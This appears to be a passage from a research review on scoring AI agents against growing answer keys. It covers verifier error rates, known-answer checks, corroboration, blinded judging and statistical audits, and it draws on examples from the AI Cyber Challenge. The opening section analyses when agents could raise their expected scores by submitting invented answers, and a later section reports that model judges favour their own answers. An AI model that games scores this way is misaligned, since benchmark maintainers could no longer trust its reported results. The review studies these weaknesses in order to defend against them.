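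| Current F1 | Chance of acceptance needed if *c* = 1 | Chance needed if *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

If the verifier accepts 25% of wrong answers, inventing answers raises an agent's expected score when its F1 is below 0.40 with *c* = 1, but only when it is below 0.18 with *c* = 3. No value of *c* deters guesses on questions where the agent's F1 is zero, because a rejected guess can't lower it further. The maintainer could fix this by calculating a single F1 from the totals over all questions, so that a rejected guess on any question lowers the overall score.

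The penalty also discourages honest discoveries. Suppose an agent with an F1 of 0.70 has a new answer with an 80% chance of being right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The answer has a 74% chance of being accepted, so it is worth submitting if *c* = 1 but not if *c* = 3, even though it is probably right.

Nobody appears to have tried this formula on a growing key. The nearest practical test is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. AI systems searched open-source programs for security flaws and tried to repair them. *Direction for Detection* (2024) explains that each team's score on a challenge shrank as its share of invalid submissions rose, to discourage teams from submitting them in bulk. The penalty was mild. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that it barely lowered the score of a team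 with 90% accuracy, and lowered scores by 6% at 50% accuracy and 13% at 40%.

Even so, the penalty changed the final ranking. Without it, the team Theori would have beaten Trail of Bits by about seven points, but Theori finished 8.7 points behind, in third place. Three teams' systems could submit a repair for a flaw they hadn't yet shown to exist. All three limited such repairs and delayed them, one until 30 minutes before the deadline, even though late submissions earned fewer points.

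Caution could lower a team's score. The organisers also sent out 13 reports of possible flaws, of which five were false alarms. The winning team's system gave a verdict only when it had an input that triggered the flaw, so it answered eight, got six right and earned 6.0 points. Another team, 42-b3yond-6ug, relied mainly on a language model's judgment, got ten right and earned 9.7. Every scored round included the penalty, so the results don't show how much of the caution it caused.

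### Hidden known-answer checks

A maintainer can measure how often the verifier accepts wrong answers by mixing in answers known to be wrong. If the true rate were 5%, the verifier would reject all of 60 wrong answers with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Rejecting all 60 therefore puts the rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. With *n* wrong answers and no false acceptances, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. A single false acceptance among the 60 raises the limit to about 8%, and the maintainer would need 93 wrong answers in total, with no more false acceptances, to bring it back to 5%.

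A 5% false-acceptance rate may still be too high. If only a tenth of the unlisted answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those, a third of the answers it admits are wrong. Showing that the rate is below 1% requires testing the verifier on about 300 wrong items with no false acceptances. Even with no false acceptances, the 120 inserted errors in *DeepFact* could only have shown that the rate was below 2.5%.

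These limits apply only to wrong answers like the ones in the test. A verifier that rejects 60 bridges in other cities may still accept Mill Lane Bridge, which has a real web page to support it. The wrong items should therefore come with the kinds of evidence that agents submit. *DeepFact* sorted the errors seen in its pilot by the stage of research at which they arose (collecting sources, analysing them or generalising from them) and inserted errors of each type. The maintainer of a growing key can do even better by reusing wrong answers that agents submitted earlier, especially any that the verifier once accepted.

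The main drawback of these safeguards is the labour they require. Nearly a quarter of the test claims that experts judged for *DeepFact* were checks. The maintainer also has to include some right answers among the items, to measure how many the verifier rejects, and replace any items that leak.

### Independent corroboration

Requiring two sources can keep out answers that rest on one bad source, but only if the two sources trace back to different records. The four web pages that repeat one misreading about Mill Lane Bridge should count as one source. Tracing sources takes extra searching, and the rule excludes any true answer with only one surviving record. How many wrong answers the rule would keep out of a growing key is unknown.

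Asking the same model again is weak corroboration. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then checked the answers. When a model that had been wrong tried the question again without seeing its first answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time.

Jin and colleagues got better results from a narrower test. It has the model answer again and turns any disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about a detail of the image. A fresh copy of the model records that detail without seeing either answer, and the record determines whether the original answer stands. A verifier could check Mill Lane Bridge similarly by asking a search agent when traffic first crossed it, without mentioning 1897. In a trial, the test rejected 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted,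 but also 12.1% of the right ones. The published counts imply that accuracy among accepted answers rose only from about 43% to 46%.

Running a program is usually stronger corroboration, though it can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. Zhang, Park and colleagues gave known flaws to Claude Code, a coding agent, to repair. Experts found that 20 of the 53 repairs that passed every automatic test were wrong. In the competition itself, one flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that ran their input once discarded valid proof. The organisers ran each input 100 times.

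### Verifiers that don't know who submitted an answer

Hiding the name of the system that submitted an answer guards against favouritism and takes almost no effort. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude's scores for its own text fell by up to 28 points when the label named Gemini as the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints chosen from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal which model had chosen a set. Without labels, the models didn't favour their own choices. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of which model had chosen it.

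File names can also reveal a system's identity. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports a small but detectable bias from them and suggests scrambling all metadata. Judges often scored a text with no informative label below one labeled with a person's or a model's name, so a maintainer who hides names should hide them for every system.

Blinding can't remove mistakes that a verifier shares with the agent. Jin and colleagues hid which model had written each wrong answer, and all six verifiers were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models'. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

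A verifier from another model family should therefore help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the answers a verifier accepted. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of its accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. Gains were largest when verifier and solver came from different families and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

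These were open models with at most 72 billion parameters and no sources to consult. Among frontier judges, Hossain and colleagues found that mixing companies made little difference, so the benefit may now be smaller. The gains were also largest in mathematics and logic, while many growing answer keys consist of facts. If a benchmark tests agents from every major family, no single verifier is neutral, so the maintainer would have to assign each agent a verifier from another family. The verifiers would differ in strictness, so each would need its own known-answer checks.

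### Rules for merging and splitting claims

A maintainer can stop an agent from turning one finding into several entries by fixing in advance what counts as one answer. For bridges, that might be one physical structure. For research findings, it might be one comparison with one outcome, so that the U-shaped accuracy curve is a single entry however many sentences describe it. A compound claim such as "The bridge opened in 1897 and was the city's first in steel" should be split in two, because either half can be wrong.

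In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams lost points for sending several repairs for one underlying flaw, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's report. Four teams responded by calculating the smallest set of repairs that would cover everything they had found. Extra proofs of the same flaw carried no accuracy penalty, and one system produced more than 1,200 of them for a single flaw.

Merging findings too freely undercounts real discoveries. One program had five separate flaws in the same function, differing only in line number, and several systems' rules treated them as duplicates. Counting repairs would also have given the wrong number, because some systems wrote a single repair that fixed all five. A person probably has to settle such cases, and the maintainer has to apply each new rule to older entries too.

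### A holding list and separate scores

An answer that the verifier can neither confirm nor refute can go on a holding list, where it counts as neither a match nor an error until better evidence turns up. This protects true answers whose evidence is behind a paywall or in an archive. Theori's system in the AI Cyber Challenge had no such list. It marked a report false if it hadn't found a matching flaw, then changed the verdict if it found one later, and the rules penalized the change.

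The holding list needs a rule for reopening cases, such as reopening one whenever another agent gives the same answer with a new source. Agents can also put unverifiable answers on the list without penalty, so the maintainer should publish how many each agent has there. Nobody seems to have tested a holding list on a growing answer key.

Publishing separate scores makes such padding visible. Suppose the original key had 20 entries and ten verified additions brought it to 30. System E supplied six of the additions, other systems four, and system G none.

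| | System E | System G |
|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 30 | 20 |
| Recall on the original key | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Verified additions supplied | 6 | 0 |
| Rejected answers | 4 | 5 |
| Undecided answers | 8 | 0 |
| F1, counting undecided answers as errors | 0.60 | 0.60 |

E and G have equal F1 scores, but G is better at finding the known answers, while E makes discoveries and submits many answers that nobody can check. E's precision is 60% if all eight undecided answers are wrong and 87% if all are right. If all eight were right and were added to the key, E's F1 would rise to 0.76 and G's would fall to 0.52. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same best-case and worst-case reasoning to show what a partial check can establish without further assumptions.

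CR-Bench-v2 partly does this by giving useful comments a separate category. Zhang, Park and colleagues likewise separate the 63 flaws that the competition scored from 25 previously unknown ones that the systems found. Separate scores take little work to produce, but they don't give a single ranking, and readers may average them anyway.

### Auditing a random sample

A maintainer can also estimate precision without adding anything to the key, by checking a random sample of a system's answers. If a system gives 2,000 answers and 150 of a random 200 are right, its precision is about 75%, give or take six points. A mistake by the checker shifts that estimate slightly and doesn't affect any other system's. Independent reviewers could have checked a random 200 of the events that only NewsCatcher's own product found and estimated, to within about seven points, what share were real and relevant.

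Agents' stated confidence can guide the sampling even if it is badly inflated. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice exam into groups by confidence, sampled from each group and weighted the groups by size. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.5 percentage points when each group's sample was proportional to its size, and 4.6 when the samples were equal. A plain random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so using confidence helped only slightly with proportional samples and increased the error with equal ones.

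### Importance sampling for knowledge-base evaluation

Checking a fresh sample for every system wastes the labels collected for earlier systems. Chaganty, Paranjape and colleagues worked out how to reuse those labels in *Importance sampling for unbiased on-demand evaluation of knowledge base population* (2017). The systems they studied extract relations from a large collection of documents, for example that Carrie Fisher is a child of Debbie Reynolds. An annual US competition scored these systems against a pooled answer key.

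The researchers first ran a leave-one-team-out test on the 2015 competition, which had 70 submissions from 18 teams. Among the top 40 systems, the median F1 loss was 15.5 points under the official rules, which require a valid supporting passage, and 2.1 points when any passage would do. Even the smaller loss exceeded the largest gap between neighbouring systems, 1.5 points. Requiring evidence thus makes pool bias much worse if the key lists only some of the valid passages.

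Their remedy is to label a random sample of each new system's answers and combine it with the old labels. The estimated precision of system *i* is

$$\hat{\pi}_i = \sum_j \frac{w_j}{n_j} \sum_{x \in \hat{X}_j} \frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}\,y(x) \qquad q_i(x) = \sum_j w_j\,p_j(x)$$

Here $\hat{X}_j$ is the sample of $n_j$ answers from system *j*, and *y*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is right and 0 if it is wrong. $p_j(x)$ is the chance of drawing *x* from system *j*'s output, and the weights $w_j$ sum to 1.

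Suppose an old and a new system each give 100 answers, 60 of them shared, and the maintainer labels 50 from each, weighting the two samples equally. To estimate the new system's precision, a shared answer counts once each time it is drawn. An answer from only the new system counts twice, because only one of the two samples could have included it, and an answer from only the old system counts zero. If the samples contain 60 shared answers, 48 of them correct, and 20 from only the new system, ten of them correct, the new system's precision is (48 + 2 × 10)/100, or 68%. The old system's sample supplies 30 of the labels used in this estimate, with no extra labeling.

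Measuring recall requires an estimate of what every system missed, which the systems' outputs can't provide. Crowdworkers therefore read randomly chosen documents in full and marked every relation. The pool's recall is the share of those relations that it contains. A system's recall is the pool's recall multiplied by the system's share of the pool's correct answers. For example, if the pool contains 40% of the relations in the sampled documents and a system found half of the pool's correct answers, the system's recall is 20%. Parallel and NewsCatcher published only the equivalent of a system's share of the pool's correct answers.

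To test the method, Chaganty and colleagues treated the 2015 labels as complete and ran 500 simulations, each with half of the teams. Sampling avoided the bias that pooling introduced into the scores. Reusing labels narrowed the typical 90% interval from 0.14 to 0.06 for precision and from 0.14 to 0.08 for recall. The number of new labels needed per system also fell quickly as more systems joined.

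They then ran a small pilot with three systems and 15,000 news articles. Labelling 500 answers cost about $150 per system, and reading 100 documents in full cost about $2,000. The three systems ranked in the same order as in the official 2016 evaluation, but their F1 scores were 10.8, 13.3 and 15.2 instead of 17.9, 24.2 and 26.6. The two evaluations sampled different subjects and measured recall differently, so the pilot doesn't show which scores were closer to the truth.

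The precision method would suit a growing key well. The recall method is harder to transfer because it draws documents from a fixed collection, which an agent searching the open web doesn't have. The recall method also assumes that readers notice every relation, but three crowdworkers deciding by majority vote found only about 78% of the names that experts marked.

### Random audits with model judges

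Recent work replaces most human labels with a model's verdicts and uses a small human sample to correct them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the two are combined because the human sample alone gives a noisy estimate and the model alone gives a biased one.

One correction uses the verifier's error rates from known-answer checks. If the verifier accepts a share *a* of a system's answers, accepts right ones at rate *s* and accepts wrong ones at rate *f*, then

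$$\text{precision} = \frac{a-f}{s-f}$$

If a verifier with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2 accepts 40% of the answers, the implied precision is only 29%. The closer *f* is to *s*, the more any error in the measured rates distorts this estimate.

Another approach, prediction-powered inference, needs no separate error rates. Suppose a model accepts 80% of 2,000 answers. In a random 200 that people also check, the model accepts 82% and the people accept 70%. The model's acceptance rate is 12 points too high in that sample, so the corrected estimate for all 2,000 is 68%. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts this method to search results, where people judge single documents but each score covers a whole query. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for such estimates. It expresses the benefit as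 an effective sample size, the number of human labels that would give an equally precise result without the model.

The savings can be small or negative. Choi and colleagues compared the error-rate correction with random auditing for 56 pairings of a tested model and a judge. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the correction saved human labels in only six pairings on a text exam and in none on an exam with images. The best pairing needed about 31% fewer labels. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were right 84% of the time, yet the correction needed four times as many labels as random auditing. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right almost as often.

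Both corrections estimate an average and don't identify which answers are wrong. They can make a system's published precision more accurate, but a maintainer still has to check each answer before adding it to the key.
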